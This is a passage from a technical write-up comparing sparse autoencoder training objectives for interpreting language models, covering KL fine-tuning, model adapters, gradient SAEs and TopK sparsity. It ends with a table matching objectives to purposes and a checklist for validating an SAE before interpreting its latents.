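The sparsity coefficients indicate how strong the downstream terms were in practice. At layer 6, the downstream variant needed a coefficient of 50 to reach an L0 of 37, whereas the purely end-to-end SAE reached an L0 of 28 with a coefficient of 3. The downstream squared error was most likely pushing latents to stay active much harder than the KL term alone does. At layer 10, the two coefficients were 1.75 and 1.5, so the downstream terms probably had very little effect there, and the downstream SAE is closer to a purely end-to-end SAE than its name suggests.

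Braun and colleagues did little tuning of this loss and think better weights probably exist. They suggest using different weights for different layers, or adding a reconstruction term at the SAE's own layer. The reconstruction term addresses suppression more directly, since it penalises shrinkage and substitution where they happen. But it also takes away some of the SAE's freedom to drop unused features, which was the reason for training end to end.

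Kaneko and colleagues propose training each layer's latents to predict the next layer's, which passes information about the output backwards with less compute than end-to-end training. Their method took 12.3 hours on Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over eight models, its output KL was 0.048, compared with 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs and 0.083 for ordinary TopK SAEs. However, if a later layer's latents omit a feature, the omission can spread to earlier layers, because the objective does little to preserve the information that feeds into that feature.

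### A short KL stage after reconstruction training

KL fine-tuning reverses the priorities, with the output entering the loss only at the end. The loss that Karvonen uses for this stage is

½ (‖a − â‖² + α · KL(ŷ, y)), where α = squared error / KL

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Training recomputes α for every batch. Suppose a batch has a squared error of 40 and a KL of 0.1. Then α is 400, both terms equal 40, and the loss is 40, the same as the squared error alone. A sparsity penalty tuned during the reconstruction phase therefore keeps about the same relative weight, and nobody has to search for a new one. A fixed α would need separate tuning for each case, because Karvonen saw the ratio vary from 50 to 1,000 across models, layers and ways of normalising activations.

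The code has to treat α as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise α · KL always equals the squared error, and the gradient contains no information about the output.

The balancing rule also limits suppression, which the one-feature model from earlier makes visible. Let ḡ be the average output sensitivity of the SAE's current errors, which is 2 × 0.1 / 40 = 0.005 in this batch. For small errors, a feature of strength a and sensitivity g then gets a latent value of

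f = a − φ / (1 + g/ḡ)

or zero if that is negative. A feature of average sensitivity loses φ/2, as it would under reconstruction alone. A feature with no effect on the output loses φ, twice as much, whereas purely end-to-end training would remove it altogether. With φ = 4 and a strength of 5, reconstruction training gives the latent a value of 3. Under the combined loss the value is 1 if the feature has no effect on the output, and 4.6 if its sensitivity is nine times the average. Fine-tuning thus shifts the SAE towards features that matter to the output without giving up on the others.

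When the SAE has no L1 penalty, leaving out a feature with no output effect still adds ½a² to the combined loss, half of what it adds under reconstruction training. The SAE may therefore drop such a feature to make room for another.

This stage uses 25 million tokens, or 0.5–10% of a typical training run. With a low learning rate that fell linearly to zero, it cut the cross-entropy increase by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, SAEs trained this way matched or beat SAEs trained on both losses from the start, and took about half as long to train.

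Training SAEs locally can save far more computation when one project needs several of them. Training six SAEs at a middle layer end to end can take 48 times as much computation to produce activations as training them locally, because the KL loss takes about four times the work of a single forward pass, the model can't stop halfway, and the SAEs can't share stored activations.

The method did worse than full end-to-end training at K = 20, where it had not finished converging. Karvonen suggests that such sparse SAEs need more data or a different learning rate. Another possible reason is that an SAE with only 20 latents per token has to leave out a great deal, so the choice of features matters more. A short stage at a low learning rate can adjust existing latents more easily than it can replace them. At K = 160, reconstruction alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

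Karvonen also fine-tuned a TopK SAE on KL divergence alone. The validation loss was virtually the same as with KL and squared error together, but reconstruction was much worse. Keeping the squared error term therefore doesn't noticeably reduce output fidelity, and it penalizes reconstructions that produce the right output from the wrong activations.

In most of the SAEs that Karvonen examined, fine-tuning changed the decoder more than the encoder. Latents should then still fire on much the same text but contribute something slightly different to the reconstruction, so labels based on activating text are likely to stay more accurate than labels based on output effects. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned only the decoder, for about 20 million tokens and with a fixed KL weight of 0.1. Every latent therefore fires exactly where it did before, and no latent can start detecting a feature that the SAE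 had omitted.

KL fine-tuning has spread to related methods. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applied it to transcoders and found that it can improve the model's performance with the transcoder inserted. Users can't tell from a public collection's activation function, such as the JumpReLU of Gemma Scope 2, whether training included a KL stage, but they can check the technical paper. They can also KL fine-tune a downloaded SAE themselves.

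### What the short stage repairs

Fine-tuning produces its gain quickly, which suggests that it fixes something simple. Karvonen trained low-rank adapters on the SAE's own weights. An adapter keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. At r = 2, an adapter on the decoder can only add a combination of two fixed vectors to each reconstruction. This recovered more than half of the gain from fine-tuning all the weights. Two vectors could not correct unrelated errors in thousands of latents, so much of the damage to the output appears to come from an error that many latents share.

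A small linear or two-layer network placed after the SAE as a correction recovered about 60% of the gain. Adding it to an SAE that was already fine-tuned brought almost no further improvement.

Wrong scale probably isn't the whole explanation. Making a reconstruction 10% longer in every direction means adding a tenth of the decoder matrix to itself. That change has the same rank as the decoder, up to 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B, so a rank-2 adapter can't make it. Karvonen also ran these comparisons on a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty to shrink its latents.

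However, a rank-2 adapter can correct the scale along one or two directions, and that might be enough. TopK SAEs can build the first principal component from many partly aligned latents. An error along that component would be shared by all of them and easy to fix with a couple of vectors. Also, the reconstruction length that minimises squared error may not be the best one for the model's output.

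This would be easy to test by fitting a single multiplier for the whole reconstruction, then one for the dominant direction only, and comparing how much each lowers the cross-entropy increase. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. A single multiplier for the whole reconstruction should recover more in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, because their latents really are too small.

If most of the gain from fine-tuning an SAE comes from one shared correction, cross-entropy can improve a lot while the set of represented features stays almost the same. A lower cross-entropy is then no evidence that the SAE has recovered any omitted feature.

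### Adapting the model to the SAE

The opposite approach keeps the SAE fixed and changes the language model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* trains low-rank adapters on the model's layers to reduce the KL divergence between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On the Gemma Scope SAEs, training on 15 million tokens cut the increase in cross-entropy caused by inserting the SAE by 30–55%. Adapted models reached a given cross-entropy 3–20 times faster than end-to-end SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and 2–10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B, although on Llama the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower cross-entropy.

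Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers, which further supports the idea that the error is simple and shared. However, the correction made the loss worse on 37% of tokens.

If adapters are added only after the SAE, the SAE's inputs and latent values stay the same, so any shrinkage or omission remains. The later layers can learn to compensate for a short vector or do without a missing feature, and an explanation of them then describes the adapted model rather than the deployed one. Adapters before the SAE add another problem, because the model may learn to produce activations that the SAE represents well. Chen and colleagues used such adapters only with TopK SAEs, because with JumpReLU the adapters could change how many latents are active.

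Two results suggest that the alteration is mild. With the adapters, the model's activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than they were without them. The adapters also had little effect on general ability once the SAE was removed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gemma-2-2B scored 50.0% with the adapters and 49.3% without, and the 9-billion-parameter version scored 68.8% with them and 70.0% without. Neither result shows that the adapted model uses the same features as the original for a particular behaviour.

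Adapting the model is most justified when studying a circuit that spans many layers, because errors from several SAEs compound quickly. With seven SAEs inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, the cross-entropy was 7.83, and adapters reduced it to 2.78. For a single SAE, Karvonen found that KL fine-tuning of the SAE, which leaves the model unchanged, worked slightly better than adapting all layers.

### Choosing latents by their effect

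Gradient SAEs, from Olmo and colleagues, use information about the output to decide which latents are active and keep squared error as the loss. Where TopK ranks latents by their value z, a gradient SAE ranks them by

z · (1 + β |d · ∇L|)

where d is the latent's decoder direction and ∇L is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy with respect to the activation. This β, set to 100,000, is unrelated to the weight of the downstream terms. The selected latents keep their ordinary values.

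If two latents with values 5 and 1 compete for the last slot, and |d · ∇L| is 0.000001 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, their scores are 5.5 and 11, so the second latent gets the slot. An ordinary TopK SAE could choose the second latent over the first only by shrinking the first.

Gradient SAEs should also be less likely than end-to-end SAEs to drop two features that cancel each other. The gradient along each feature is large and the formula takes absolute values, so both latents get high scores. Features with large activations but no effect on the output are still at a disadvantage, so gradient SAEs can omit them when slots are scarce.

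On GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and degraded the model's predictions slightly less. At 32 active latents, 34% of gradient SAE latents were dead, against 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. The clearest benefit was in steering, where adding a latent's direction raised the probability of its associated words more than five times as much, on average, as with TopK SAEs. The strongest latents of both kinds had about equally strong effects, so most of the difference came from gradient SAEs having fewer latents with no effect. Three human raters judged gradient and TopK latents similarly interpretable and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

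The gradient creates practical problems. Computing it takes a forward and backward pass through the later layers every time the SAE is used, not just during training. The gradient of cross-entropy also depends on the next token in the text, so the active latents partly depend on text the model has not yet seen, and at the end of a prompt there is no next token. A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, and Olmo and colleagues note that models may be insensitive to small changes around an activation but still respond to larger ones.

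### Sparsity without an L1 penalty

Replacing the L1 penalty is the simplest improvement and works with any of the objectives above. It removes only the pressure that shrinks latent activations, so omission and substitution remain, and a purely end-to-end SAE still needs a reconstruction term to determine the length of its output.

In comparisons by Gao and colleagues, TopK did best overall on sparsity, reconstruction and how little it harmed the language model's predictions, with Gated SAEs comparable on reconstruction. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. Raising k after training doesn't help much on tokens for which a fixed k is too small, because reconstruction soon gets worse as k rises above its training value.

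Gao and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training at two sparsity levels at once, adding an eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k. The SAE then works across a range of k, and a fixed activation threshold can replace TopK after training, so that complex tokens get more latents than simple ones. Reconstruction at the original k becomes slightly worse.

Gated SAEs, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, are harder to combine with end-to-end training. Their L1 penalty applies only to the scores that determine which latents are on. The on/off decision has no useful gradient, so the loss needs an extra term that trains these scores to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. In end-to-end training, this term could use either squared error or KL. Squared error would let reconstruction determine which features the SAE detects, which might preserve features that don't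 affect the output. KL would need another pass through the model. With shared encoder weights, a Gated SAE computes the same function as a JumpReLU SAE, whose L0 penalty avoids the extra term.

### From purpose to procedure

The purpose of the SAE narrows the choice considerably.

| Purpose | Suitable objective | Suppression to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining particular outputs | TopK or JumpReLU trained on reconstruction, then KL fine-tuning with squared error | Rare features that matter on the prompts in question |
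| Searching for information the model doesn't express | Reconstruction only, with as many latents as affordable | Faint features |
| Finding a small set of features that accounts for the output | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction, without L1 | Omission of unused features; substitution |
| Steering | Gradient SAE, or a reconstruction-trained SAE with its latents filtered by output effect | Latents with inconsistent effects |
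| Tracing circuits through many SAEs at once | Fixed SAEs with an adapted model | Differences between the adapted and the original model |

The table omits purely end-to-end training because adding a downstream reconstruction loss to it takes almost no extra compute. Purely end-to-end training is still useful as a research baseline for how few latents the output requires.

Someone who already has a purely end-to-end SAE can continue training it on the combined loss. This should restore the reconstructions' length and much of their direction. It probably won't bring back most omitted features, because a ReLU latent that never fires gets no gradient. Starting again from a reconstruction-trained SAE is safer, and a public one may already exist for the same layer.

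Before interpreting latents, train or download a reconstruction-trained SAE for the same layer as a baseline, and keep the evaluation text separate from the training text. Then:

1. Measure the output KL on the prompts to be explained, token by token. If it is high on the tokens that matter, stop, because the SAE doesn't reproduce the behaviour.
2. Compute the scale bias γ without position 0. If it is far from the baseline's, don't compare latent values or choose steering strengths until the reconstructions have been rescaled.
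3. Repeat the training with another seed. If the latents that carry the explanation have no counterpart in the second run, don't present them as the model's features.
4. Find baseline latents with no counterpart in the SAE, and ablate their directions in the original model on the same prompts. If the output changes, the explanation lacks something the model uses.
5. Change the prompt, or disable an attention head after the SAE, and compare how the output changes with and without the SAE. If the two models respond differently, the SAE reproduces the output by another route, and any circuit traced through it is unreliable.

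If step 1 or step 4 fails, the SAE usually has too few active latents or the wrong training text for this behaviour, and the first thing to try is a larger k or more relevant text. If step 3 or step 5 fails, the objective is probably the cause, and training more on reconstruction, at the SAE's own layer or at later ones, is better than training more on the output.
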